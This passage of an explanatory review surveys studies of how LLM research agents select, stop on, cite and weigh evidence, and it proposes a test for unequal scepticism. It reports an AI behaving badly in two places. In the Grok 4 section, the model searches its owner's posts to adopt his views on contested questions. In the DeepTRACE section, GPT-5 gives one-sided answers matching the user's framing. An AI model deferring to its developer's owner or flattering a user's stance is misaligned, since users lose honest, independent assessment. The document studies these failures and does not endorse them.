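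An agent's earlier steps can also keep it on an unproductive line of search. In a third set of worlds, Xiao and Yu filled the agent's history with either ten steps along a dead end or ten neutral steps of the same length. Qwen3-Next later switched to a productive line of search 87% of the time after the neutral steps and 23.5% of the time after the dead end. Seven other models also switched less often after the dead end, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and MiniMax's rate did not change. Describing the earlier steps as another assistant's rather than the agent's own made no detectable difference, which is evidence against the idea that the agents were defending their own past decisions. More likely, they were continuing the pattern of the text already in their history.

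### Two instructions to look at the other side

Xiao and Yu then tried two simple remedies on six models, again with a wrong guess from the user. They told the agent either to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" or to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table gives the changes in percentage points compared with no added instruction.

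| Model | Search for contrary evidence: opened counter-evidence | Search for contrary evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: opened counter-evidence | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
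| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |

Sol had lost 42 points because of the wrong guess, and searching for contrary evidence restored almost all of them. The instruction to read both sides helped Luna and Sol less, perhaps because an agent cannot open a source for a candidate answer that has not appeared in its search results.

GLM-5 gained 30 points while opening hardly any more counter-evidence, so the instruction must have changed what it did with documents it was already reading. MiniMax opened more counter-evidence and answered worse. The results do not explain why, but they show that the number of opposing pages an agent opens is not a reliable measure of how well it weighs them.

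The test also favored the instructions because the user's guess was always wrong, so evidence against the leading answer usually supported the correct one. If the guess had been right, the same instruction would have sent the agent looking for the later, mistaken records. Xiao and Yu present the results as exploratory, and a fuller test would include correct guesses.

### Pages that agents cite without opening

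Agents on the open web may open even fewer documents. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) checked the logs of two models that each wrote 65 research reports using web search. Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). For the rest, they relied on what the search tool returned, which was typically a snippet of about 585 characters for Luna.

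A snippet often has room for a finding but not for its limitations, so an agent that relies on snippets will miss caveats on both sides. This becomes an asymmetry if the agent opens the full text mainly when the snippet contradicts the answer it favors. Singha Roy and colleagues did not check whether the opened pages reached different conclusions from the unopened ones.

They did test whether access to the full text helps. Using language models as judges, they estimated the share of a report's main claims that were materially stronger or broader than its sources justified. As with MiniMax, having the right pages solved only part of the problem. Giving the models the full text of the documents they had cited lowered the share of such claims from 29% to 23% for Luna and from 61% to 51% for Sonnet 5. Adding instructions to match each claim to the evidence lowered it further, to 12% for Luna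 and 25% for Sonnet 5.

### Stopping

An agent can bias its answer just by stopping when the pages it has read favor one side. Suppose that half of a large pool of equally good pages report a link with cancer and half report none, and that an agent opens pages at random. It stops as soon as it has read more "no link" pages than "link" pages, or after three pages, and sides with the majority. Half of its searches end after one page, and overall it answers "no link" 62.5% of the time. An agent that always read three pages would do so 50% of the time.

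Raising the page limit increases this bias. With a limit of nine pages, the same rule produces "no link" in 75% of searches, because "no link" has more chances to take the lead. The agent judges every page correctly and reports the majority accurately, so an auditor could detect the bias only by knowing how much longer the agent would have searched if the early pages had supported the opposite answer.

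Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, propose a standard for when to stop. They rate the evidence an agent has found as clear or unclear and as sufficient or insufficient, and an ideal agent answers only when the evidence is both clear and sufficient. With that standard, an asymmetric stopping rule is one where

P(answer | state of the evidence, "yes" leads) ≠ P(answer | state of the evidence, "no" leads)

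The people watching a paper strip for a color change had such a rule, because they waited longer when they disliked the result. The studies below show that agents stop too early, but none compares the two probabilities.

*DRNOISE* (2026) shows how one page can shorten a search. In one of its 100 tasks, an agent must find which supplier held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No truthful document states the answer, so the agent has to combine certificates, schedules and arrival records. The experimenters then added one short trade review that named the wrong supplier outright.

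With that document in the collection, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from about 82% to 16%. It made 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. When the experimenters gave it all the records and the false document together, without requiring a search, it answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly. The model could weigh the evidence well enough, but it usually had not collected all of it when it had to search.

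In ten of the 68 tasks where the model switched from the right answer to the false one, it had already retrieved a complete set of records, so stopping early does not explain every error. The experiment also does not show a preference for one conclusion, because the false answer was always the one that a document stated directly. Replacing one set of records with a report that stated the true answer raised correct answers from 12 to 63. If agents treat contested questions in the same way, they will tend to favor the side with more pages that state a plain verdict, and to stop searching once they find such a page.

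Shopping agents make a similar mistake. On the hardest tasks in *CAVEAT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times, each time stopping on the first of 88 pages of results and buying a product that met the requirements but was not the best available. Stopping after a few acceptable options is sensible if the top results are a fair sample of the rest, as the paper notes, but it becomes a weakness when someone else controls the ranking.

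An early commitment is also hard to undo because most deep research agents follow a single line of search, as *Explore Before Committing* (2026) describes. On BrowseComp, a test with questions about hard-to-find facts, most failures came from mistakes in early exploration.

Many agents stop for reasons unrelated to what they have found. Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Maze*, found that several popular systems failed on more than half of a sample of BrowseComp questions, mostly because they ran out of context, reached their search limit or gave up too soon. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents rarely acted on their own judgements of the evidence when deciding whether to stop. When allowed to answer without evidence, the small model Qwen3-8B answered 55% of one set of questions before receiving any real results. An agent that ignores the evidence when it stops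 is not especially likely to stop when the evidence favours one particular side, but its answer may still rest on too few pages, which makes the order of the results matter more.

### The average of the pool and the average of what an agent read

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measure how far an agent's reading differs from what was available. They start with a fixed candidate pool of *N* documents and give each one a score *Y* between −1 (opposes the claim) and +1 (supports it). The pool average is

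pool average = (*Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*ₙ) / *N*

with *n* = *N*. They compare this with the average score of the documents the agent read.

Suppose a pool has two supporting pages, scored +1, and two opposing ones, scored −1, so its average score is 0. An agent opens one page per search, and the ranking gives it a 40% chance of opening each supporting page and a 10% chance of opening each opposing one. Over many searches, the pages it reads average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which looks like solid support for the claim.

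An auditor who knows these probabilities can correct the figure by dividing each score by *N* times the page's chance of selection:

| Page opened | Probability | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either supporting page | 80% | +1 | 1 / (4 × 0.4) = 0.625 |
| Either opposing page | 20% | −1 | −1 / (4 × 0.1) = −2.5 |

The corrected scores average 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0, which is the pool average. An opposing page counts for more because the agent was unlikely to open it.

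The correction is right on average but can be far off for one search, and −2.5 is not even on the scale. To steady it, Xiao and colleagues first predict every document's score from information available before the search. They then correct only the errors in those predictions:

estimate = average prediction + (1/*K*) × Σ (*Y*ₜ − *m*ₜ) / (*N* × *p*ₜ × *s*ₜ)

Here *K* is the maximum number of rounds, *m*ₜ is the predicted score of the document read in round *t*, *p*ₜ is the probability of choosing that document, and *s*ₜ is the probability that the search lasts until round *t*. Dividing by *s*ₜ gives documents read in later rounds more weight, to make up for searches that ended earlier. Xiao and colleagues prove that this estimate equals the pool average in expectation, even if the predictions are poor.

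The proof requires accurate probabilities and a nonzero chance of reading every document. If an agent can never reach 30% of the pool, the method gives a range 0.6 wide on a scale that is 2 wide. In practice, Xiao and colleagues pull the estimate partway back towards the predictions. This makes it more stable, but the guarantee no longer applies.

On 200 medical questions from systematic reviews, the method's corrected estimate had an average error of 0.158, compared with 0.174 for the simple average of what the agent had read. Reversing the ranking to put opposing studies before supporting ones changed the corrected estimate by 0.148 and the simple average by 0.245.

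The improvement was much larger with a public deep research agent on 36 debate topics, where the average error fell from 0.573 to 0.229. But the predictions alone, which ignored everything the agent had read, had an error of 0.240, so most of the gain came from them. In a test with up to ten rounds on debate topics, the correction had an error of 0.310. A simpler method, which pulled the average of what the agent had read towards a typical value from other questions, had a lower error of 0.243.

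The pool average may also differ from the truth about a question, because it gives every document equal weight unless the auditor chooses otherwise. Several articles about one study would each count in full. The method requires the probability of every choice, which would be a problem for an outsider auditing a commercial product. Xiao and colleagues could record these probabilities only because they had replaced the public agent's search tool with their own.

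### Why the correction cannot measure a search policy

Xiao and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot use the same method to find out how much a ranking or a stopping rule changes what an agent reads. In the example with four pages, reversing the ranking would change the average score of what the agent reads from 0.6 to −0.6, an effect of 1.2. The corrected average is 0 under both rankings, so comparing the corrected figures would suggest that the ranking had no effect.

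The general proof takes one line. If an estimate has the pool average as its expected value under every search policy, then for any two policies

expected difference = pool average − pool average = 0

however differently the two policies make the agent read. The better a method is at removing the influence of the search, the less it can reveal about that influence.

To measure the effect, a researcher has to change the policy and rerun the search. Xiao and colleagues did this with two fairly small models on 200 medical questions each. The agent either chose its own documents or received random ones, and it either decided when to stop or always continued for ten rounds. They ran each of the four combinations three times per question, for a total of 4,800 searches. Agents that could choose when to stop stopped after about five rounds.

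Letting the agent choose its documents tended to affect a given question in the same direction each time. The repeatability of this effect across the three repeats was about 0.68, where 1 means that a question shows the same effect every time. The effect of letting the agent decide when to stop was mostly unpredictable, with a repeatability of only about 0.10. As the proof implies, differences between corrected estimates poorly predicted the measured effect of selection, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.24.

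What an agent read early also affected the rest of its search. In the test with the public agent, each pair of searches began with the same query and differed only in whether supporting or opposing documents ranked first. By the fourth round, the agent had issued different queries in 64% of the pairs and read different sequences of documents in 75%.

These experiments support paying more attention to how agents choose documents than to when they stop, at least for medical questions and models of this kind. But Xiao and colleagues report how repeatable the two effects were, not their average size, so it is unclear how much either decision usually changes the evidence an agent reads.

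## Which sources AI systems trust and cite

Agents choose documents partly by publisher, written as *s* in the evidence standard *w*(*q*, *d*, *u*, *s*). Experimenters can isolate the effect of the publisher's name by giving a model the same text under different names. Audits of deployed systems instead count which sources the systems cite, which is easier but doesn't show why they cite them.

### The same text under different names

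Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on invented facts. Each prompt contained two small tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to pick one of the two values. The people, places and companies were fictional, and so were the sources, so training had taught the models nothing about either. The measure is

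source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

where A is one of the two values. A result of 0.1 means that naming the sources made the model 10 percentage points more likely to choose A.

All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked as having no source. When both tables had a source, the models generally ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. They also tended to prefer newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

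Repetition easily overturned this ranking. When the prompt showed a social media user's table twice and the government's table once, every model preferred the social media version. When two users instead shared a single copy of the table, the models still preferred the government's. Repeating the table therefore influenced the models more than adding a second source did, which fits Naphade's finding that models treat rewordings of one document as further evidence.

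The models could not reason before answering, and the facts were uncontroversial details. When the models could also say that the question was unanswerable, which was the correct response, most still chose a value most of the time. Asking a model which source it finds more credible cannot replace such a test, because in 38 of 195 comparisons the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it showed when choosing between facts.

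*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but were attributed to different real outlets, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the text would choose each outlet about half the time. The larger models instead strongly favored some outlets, and their rankings of the outlets were similar. These preferences depended on how the outlet was labeled. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its own name, but only 53% of the time under its X handle.

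Khan and colleagues then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that sets articles from left-leaning, center and right-leaning outlets side by side. The models had to choose one of three articles. Showing the outlets' names substantially changed their choices, and most of the larger models favored left-leaning and center outlets. This preference was largely for the name. When the researchers swapped the labels, models still chose right-leaning articles if they carried the name of a left-leaning or center outlet. Khan and colleagues describe the names as strengthening a tilt against right-leaning articles, so the names do not explain all of it. Telling the models not to favor any source did little and sometimes increased the preference.

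### Agents that pass over the better item

A model may rely less on names when it runs its own searches and has a specific request to satisfy. Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Source Preference in the Wild*, using 12 agents and 4,822 requests for products, hotels and scholarly papers. They compared items from different websites that appeared in the same list of results and met the same requirements. They also rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position, because agents tend to favor certain positions.

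Every agent preferred some websites and avoided others in all three areas. For example, 10 of the 12 agents preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia. Song and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other. The table gives the median share of cases in which the agent chose the worse item, excluding cases in which it chose both or neither.

| Website of the worse item | Website of the better item | Agent chose the worse item |
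|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

Song and colleagues swapped only the website labels on two equally suitable items, keeping each item's title and text, to rule out differences between the websites' items that the list of requirements did not capture. Agents chose an item more often when it carried the preferred website's label, by 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 3 to 24 for hotels and 9 to 21 for papers. A few of the smaller differences for hotels could be due to chance. The agents chose between only two items, so a label probably has less influence in a full page of results.

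Choosing a hotel is very different from weighing evidence about aspartame, but searching for papers is more similar. An agent that skips a relevant study because of the website hosting it gives that study a *w* of 1, whatever it found.

### When a name suggests a conclusion

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested opinions instead of facts. Four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 social, political and health topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten descriptions of the author, for 192,000 ratings in all. With no author given, average agreement was above 90%.

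Agreement fell when the prompt attributed the same statements to "a person from China". The effect was largest for politics and international relations:

| Model | Change in agreement compared with no author |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral | −4.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement in favor of Taiwan's sovereignty was 85% when the prompt attributed it to "a person" and 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The reason in its output was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, which holds that Taiwan is part of China. The model, which is from a Chinese company, also dropped from 50% to 0% agreement on two similar statements when the prompt said that the model had written them.

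The model seems to have rated the statement lower because its conclusion didn't match the one suggested by the description of its author. If anything, the unexpected stance should have made the statement more credible, as when a trade body reports harm from its own industry's product.

The effect also changed with the topic. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements from Chinese authors (up 1.2 points) and slightly less with statements from American ones (down 1.5 points). A general distrust of Chinese sources would not produce that pattern. However, the models rated their agreement with short opinions, and those ratings may not predict how much weight a model would give a study by the same author.

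### When a name has earned its weight

A source's name is useful because it helps predict things a reader cannot check, such as whether a newspaper verified a quotation. A source deserves weight if it has been accurate on questions whose answers are now known, though that record may apply to one subject and not another. The models Khan and colleagues tested made this distinction well in some cases. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers and 19% of the time for computer vision papers.

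Other preferences had no such justification. Khan and colleagues found that models treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt stated it in years or as a founding date, although both convey the same information.

A source's name should also matter less once the agent can check the document. If a journal's trials usually have good control groups, its name is evidence that a trial the agent knows only from a headline had one too. But if the agent has read the methods section and found no control group, the journal's usual standard is no longer a reason to assume there was one.

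Song and colleagues showed how training can teach a model to rely on the name anyway. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products from invented shops. In one version, one shop had the better product in 80% of the 5,000 training examples. After training, the models chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time even when both products met the request equally well. When the shop had the better product in 20% of the examples, the models chose its product 25% to 29% of the time. With an even split, they showed almost no preference.

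The models had learned a real pattern, since one shop usually did have the better product, but they wrongly kept applying it when nothing about the products favored either one. A language model could learn a similar shortcut about news outlets if the people who rate its answers tend to prefer those that cite certain newspapers.

Agents rely more on their preference for a source when other information is missing. When a request specified a price and the product descriptions omitted it, agents sometimes assumed that the preferred shop would be cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both descriptions reduced the preference in all five models that Song and colleagues tested, by between 3 and 28 percentage points. But Qwen3.5-27B still chose the preferred shop about 94% of the time, so missing prices explain little of its behavior. Search snippets often omit a study's methods, so agents that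 rely on them could make similar assumptions about the publisher.

#### Equally good outlets with different conclusions

Suppose two outlets each publish ten independent reports on a question, and each report should get a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the answer it supports. Eight of outlet A's reports support "yes" and two support "no", while two of outlet B's support "yes" and eight support "no". Each answer has ten supporting reports, so a system that starts at even odds should end at even odds.

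Now suppose the system distrusts outlet B and gives its reports a weight of only 1.5. Outlet A's six extra "yes" reports multiply the odds by 3⁶, or 729. Outlet B's six extra "no" reports divide them by 1.5⁶, or about 11.4. The final odds are 64 to 1 in favor of "yes", a probability of about 98%.

A conclusion swap would not detect this, because the system gives outlet B's "yes" reports the same low weight as its "no" reports. Strictly speaking, the system has no conclusion-dependent asymmetry. The fault is the lower rating, which is wrong only because the two outlets are equally reliable. If outlet B's reports deserved a weight of 1.5, 64 to 1 would be the correct answer.

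The experiments with names show that the names matter, but they do not compare the preferences with each outlet's accuracy, so they do not show which of these situations applies to real news outlets. A fair comparison would need claims from both sides of politics that later evidence had settled. Judging outlets against the model's own opinions would make an outlet seem reliable just for agreeing with the model.

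### What deployed systems cite

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analyzed 366,087 citations from about 24,000 user conversations with 12 AI search models between March and May 2025. News outlets accounted for 9% of the citations. Yang took each outlet's political leaning from a dataset that records who shared its links on Twitter, using accounts that researchers had matched to US voter records. The scale runs from −1 (shared mainly by Democrats) to +1 (shared mainly by Republicans). Yang classified outlets below −0.33 as left-leaning and those above 0.33 as right-leaning.

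| Provider | News citations to left-leaning outlets | To right-leaning outlets | To high-quality outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

Most of the remaining citations went to center outlets. The gap between left and right persisted after Yang controlled for the topic and type of question, the user's country and other factors. But most of the questions were not about politics, so many of these citations may have supported statements about technology or sport.

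A few outlets can strongly affect such figures. Reuters and the Associated Press together received 35% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's political balance depends heavily on how the scale rates those two agencies. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Media Source Matters More Than Content* that specific outlets may disproportionately influence what users of AI search see.

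User feedback seems unlikely to correct a political tilt in the sources AI systems cite. Yang looked at 1,534 comparisons in which people chose between two answers that both cited news. People tended to prefer longer answers, but neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited outlets had a statistically significant effect on their choice.

Citations in political fact-checking show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge claims that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organization, had already rated. They analyzed the citations of two OpenAI models with web search, GPT-4o Search and its smaller version. Both mostly cited sources that had high reliability scores and left-of-center audiences. They cited PolitiFact most often, and 44% to 46% of their answers linked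 to its article on the exact claim. Citing that article is reasonable, but the tilt toward sources with left-of-center audiences remained when DeVerna and colleagues excluded PolitiFact.

DeVerna and colleagues say the tilt toward left-leaning sources could come from the model, the search system or the available information. For example, if the most reliable sources on these claims tend to have left-leaning audiences, a system that selects only for reliability will cite mostly left-leaning sources.

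Giving models a fixed list of outlets can reduce differences in which sources are available to them. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) used a list of ten. ChatGPT and Claude mostly cited the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN, and rarely cited the *Washington Examiner*, the *New York Post* or Fox News. However, 62.5% of Claude's citations and 99.4% of Gemini's were to sources outside the list. A fixed list also doesn't ensure that every outlet covered every claim.

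The studies define "left-leaning" differently. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* puts the *New York Times* and CNN on the left, while Yang's cut-off puts both in the center. PolitiFact scores about −0.3 on the audience scale, close to that cut-off. An outlet's audience is also a poor guide to the stance of a particular article. A newspaper whose readers are mostly Democrats may accurately report a study that supports a Republican policy.

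### Why citation counts need a candidate pool

A count of citations shows what a system selected but not what it could have selected. Suppose there are 60 pages on a question, 40 supporting a claim and 20 opposing it, and a system cites nine of the supporting pages and one of the opposing ones. For each side,

selection rate = pages cited / pages available

The system cited 9 of the 40 supporting pages (22.5%) and 1 of the 20 opposing pages (5%), so it was 4.5 times as likely to cite a supporting page. If it had cited both kinds at the same rate, its ten citations would have included about seven supporting pages and three opposing ones.

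The same ten citations would mean something else if the candidate pool were different:

| Supporting pages available | Opposing pages available | Selection rate, supporting | Selection rate, opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 22.5% | 5% |
| 90 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 180 | 10 | 5% | 10% |

In each row, 90% of the citations support the claim, but the system favors supporting pages in the first row, treats both sides equally in the second and favors opposing pages in the third. An auditor who saw only the citations could not tell these systems apart. Yang's figures have the same limitation, because they omit how many suitable articles from each group of outlets the systems could have cited. Requiring equal numbers of citations from each side would not solve this, since it could create false balance.

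Even with the pool, one answer is weak evidence. If the system in the first row chose ten of the 60 pages at random, it would cite at most one opposing page about 8% of the time, so an auditor would need to find the same gap across many questions.

Unequal selection rates can also result from differences in page quality rather than a double standard. If only 18 of the 40 supporting pages and 2 of the 20 opposing pages were of good quality, the system would have cited half of the good pages on each side. To check for this, an auditor has to rate the quality of every page without considering its conclusion.

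The unequal treatment may also have occurred before the language model received any pages. If the search engine returned 18 supporting pages and two opposing ones, and the model cited nine and one of them, then it cited half of each side's pages and the search engine caused the imbalance. Separate selection rates for the pages returned, opened and cited would show where the imbalance arose.

#### What is in the pool

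An AI system may be unable to read some of the web pages that bear on a question. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites earlier research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers (the programs that collect web pages for AI companies) more often than sites containing misinformation do. If most of the reputable outlets on one side of a dispute block these crawlers, a system could cite weaker pages for that side without having judged the better ones.

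Allaham and Diakopoulos audited ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection program classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. The share was highest for questions about the environment. Such pages may be accurate, but AI makes it easy to publish many versions of the same claim. That would increase the number of pages supporting one side, and models that respond to repetition may then treat the copies as additional evidence.

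The mix of sources also varies greatly between countries. In *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini Flash 2.0 a total of 280 questions about politics in Japan and the United States. Political parties' websites accounted for 60% to 65% of the citations in answers about Japan, compared with 25% to 45% in answers about the United States. Because the models were the same, one or more of the available pages, the search results and the treatment of those pages almost certainly differed between the two countries. The citation counts are not enough to separate these explanations.

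### One-sided answers to debate questions

The *DeepTRACE* audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues examined the arguments in an answer rather than the politics of its sources. The wording of its 168 debate questions favored one side, and an answer passed if it included at least one point for each side. The results describe the products as of 27 August 2025.

| Research mode | One-sided answers | One-sided and very confident | Approximate number of relevant statements per answer |
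|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 124 |
| YouChat | 63.1% | 19.6% | 24 |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 5.6% | 7 |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 11.2% | 3 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 5 |

GPT-5 gave one-sided answers somewhat less often in research mode than with ordinary web search, where the rate was 69.7%. Even so, reports with well over a hundred relevant statements often had none supporting one of the sides.

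The last column multiplies each system's average number of statements by the share that helped to answer the question. The results are rough because the averages also include 135 questions that were not debates. They may partly explain the high figures for Gemini and Copilot, since when an answer contains only three to five relevant statements, all of them can easily fall on the same side, or none may take a side.

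The measure also counts an answer with no arguments for or against as one-sided, so a cautious answer that gave only background information would get the same score as one that argued for only one side. This may have affected Copilot, which had the most one-sided answers but none that were also very confident. The audit does not report how many answers contained only neutral statements.

A language model classified each statement as for, against or neutral, and these labels determined whether an answer counted as one-sided. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give no figure for how well the labels correlated with human annotators' judgements. For other automated judgements, they found a correlation of 0.72 on how confident an answer sounded and 0.62 on whether a source supported a statement.

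#### Bottled water

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5 Deep Research why bottled water should be banned, and separately why it should not be. It gave mostly one-sided answers in opposite directions. The answer against a ban said that bottled water has the smallest environmental footprint of any packaged drink. It also cited a university where the number of plastic bottles in the waste rose by 8.5% after a ban, as students bought other drinks.

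Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this sycophancy, which is one possible explanation. But a question that begins "why should we" can also be a request for arguments on one side. A student preparing for a debate, for example, might ask it without holding the opinion. A one-sided answer would then follow the instruction, although a short note about the opposing case would still help a user who meant it as an open question.

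The two answers are one example, and the audit does not measure how often opposite wordings produced opposite answers. The answers also do not show that the system judged any study differently. It may have searched for different pages each time, or found the same pages and left out those that did not fit the question. Accepting the university study in one answer and dismissing it as a single small case in the other would be stronger evidence of an uneven standard.

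### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's posts

In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The computer scientist Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. When he asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and told it to answer in one word, Grok searched X for posts by Musk that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. The Decoder (2025) reported similar searches on abortion and US immigration, and noted that Grok had no official instruction to follow Musk's views.

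On 15 July, Willison quoted xAI's explanation that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model's reasoning stated that as an AI it had no opinion. xAI said the reasoning also identified the model as Grok 4, made by xAI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. According to The Decoder, xAI had earlier said that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model. xAI then changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, and published the details.

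The explanation fits Willison's test, in which he asked Grok for its own opinion. No document could show which side Grok supported, so it searched for someone whose opinion could substitute for its own. The same behavior would do more harm on a factual question, where Musk's posts would compete with evidence. Musk's connection to the company doesn't indicate how accurate his posts on Gaza or abortion are.

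This differs from sycophancy because Grok favored the opinion of its developer's owner, regardless of the user's. Two users with opposite views could have received the same answer, so a test that varied only the user's opinion might have found nothing wrong. An audit of citations could also have missed the problem, since a one-word answer need not cite anything. The evidence was in the search query, which named the person whose posts Grok was searching for.

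## How to test whether a system is equally sceptical of both sides

Swapping a document's conclusion can show whether a system judges the document by what it concludes, and changing the user can show whether the user's wishes affect that judgment. None of the experiments described so far combined the two using matched documents. A researcher could do this by giving a system versions of the same studies with opposite findings, writing prompts from users who hope for opposite answers, and counting the flaws the system raises in each combination.

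### Writing the studies

The researcher first invents a study of whether a sweetener is linked to cancer and writes two versions of it, one that finds a link and one that doesn't, keeping the method, sample and length the same. The 1979 death penalty experiment also paired each method with both findings.

Changing the finding can also change how strong the evidence is. Suppose that a real link would raise cancer rates by 20%, and that the study's estimates have a standard error of 10 percentage points (roughly, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth). If the errors follow a normal distribution, an estimate of *x*% has

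likelihood ratio in favor of a link = e^((*x* − 10)/5)

An estimated increase of 20% multiplies the odds of a link by 7.4, and an estimate of 0% divides them by 7.4, so the two findings are equally strong evidence for opposite conclusions. A version that reported a 5% increase as "no significant link" would divide the odds by only 2.7, so a system would be right to give it less weight.

Both versions also need the same flaws, and each flaw must be equally damaging to either finding. Industry funding is unsuitable because it is a reason to doubt a "no link" result but makes a "link" result more credible. Careless measurement of people's diets is also unsuitable, since random errors tend to hide a real link. Losing a fifth of the participants' records at random would be fairer. The researcher lists the planted flaws in advance and later checks which ones the system mentions.

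The researcher should include some plainly worse studies, like Koehler's bad telepathy reports, to check whether the system detects differences in quality.

### Writing the users

The users' messages should differ as little as the studies do. One user might write, "I told my family to keep buying this sweetener, and I hope I was right." Another might write the same sentence with "stop" instead of "keep". A neutral user mentions only that the family has been discussing the sweetener. Some runs can attribute the same hope to a third person, as BASIL did with opinions, to check whether the system responds to the user's own hope or to any mention of one.

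A test of unequal scepticism needs users who state a hope and then ask an open question, without telling the system what to look for. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) gives models a fixed summary of a study's results with one of four instructions, including one to focus exclusively on weaknesses and another to look for any possible positive signal. A model that finds more weaknesses when told to focus on them is following instructions, so the difference is not evidence of unequal scepticism. The experiment is still useful for separating changes in tone from changes in the facts reported.

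The researcher tests each combination of study and user in a separate conversation, so that one version cannot affect the system's answer to the other. If a conversation includes several studies, the researcher randomizes their order. The researcher also rotates the invented journal names so that each appears equally often with each finding.

### What to record

No single measure is enough, because a system could treat two studies alike in one way and differently in another.

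| Measure | How to obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws raised | Check the answer against the list of planted flaws | A short answer may leave out flaws the system noticed |
| Credibility rating | Ask for a rating in a separate conversation | People learn from studies they rate poorly, and models may too |
| Citation | Note whether the answer cites the study and how much space it gets | A system can cite a study in order to dismiss it |
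| Weight in the answer | Compare the system's stated probability with and without the study | Stated probabilities vary between runs |
| Further searching | Count later searches, especially for criticism of the study | Only works with a search agent |

To measure weight, the researcher keeps the user the same and adds or removes the study:

*w* = odds of the study's conclusion with the study / odds without it

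Suppose a user hopes for "no link", and the system puts the probability of a link at 40% before reading anything. A "link" study raises this to 50%, so the odds of a link rise from 2:3 to 1:1, and *w* is 1.5. In another conversation with the same user, the matched "no link" study lowers the probability from 40% to 18%, so *w* is 3. The system has given the unwelcome study less weight. Treating the user's hope as evidence could explain the starting probability of 40%, but not the difference in *w*.

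Testing a search agent also requires a fixed collection of pages and the same search tool in every run. The comparison should use the pages the agent read, because adjusting them to match the whole candidate pool would remove the effect of the agent's search choices.

### A difference of differences

The numbers below are invented. They give the share of studies in which the system raised at least one planted flaw.

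| User | "Link" studies | "No link" studies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopes for no link | 55% | 30% | 25 points |
| Neutral | 45% | 35% | 10 points |
| Hopes for a link | 40% | 45% | −5 points |

With the user who hopes for no link, the system raised flaws in 55% of unwelcome studies and 30% of welcome ones. But it also criticized the "link" studies more often for the neutral user, so the user's hope cannot account for the whole gap of 25 points. The user-dependent asymmetry is

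(unwelcome − welcome) − (same studies with a neutral user) = (55 − 30) − (45 − 35) = 15 points

The other 10 points are a conclusion-dependent asymmetry if the studies really match. If they don't, some of the 10 points may be deserved.

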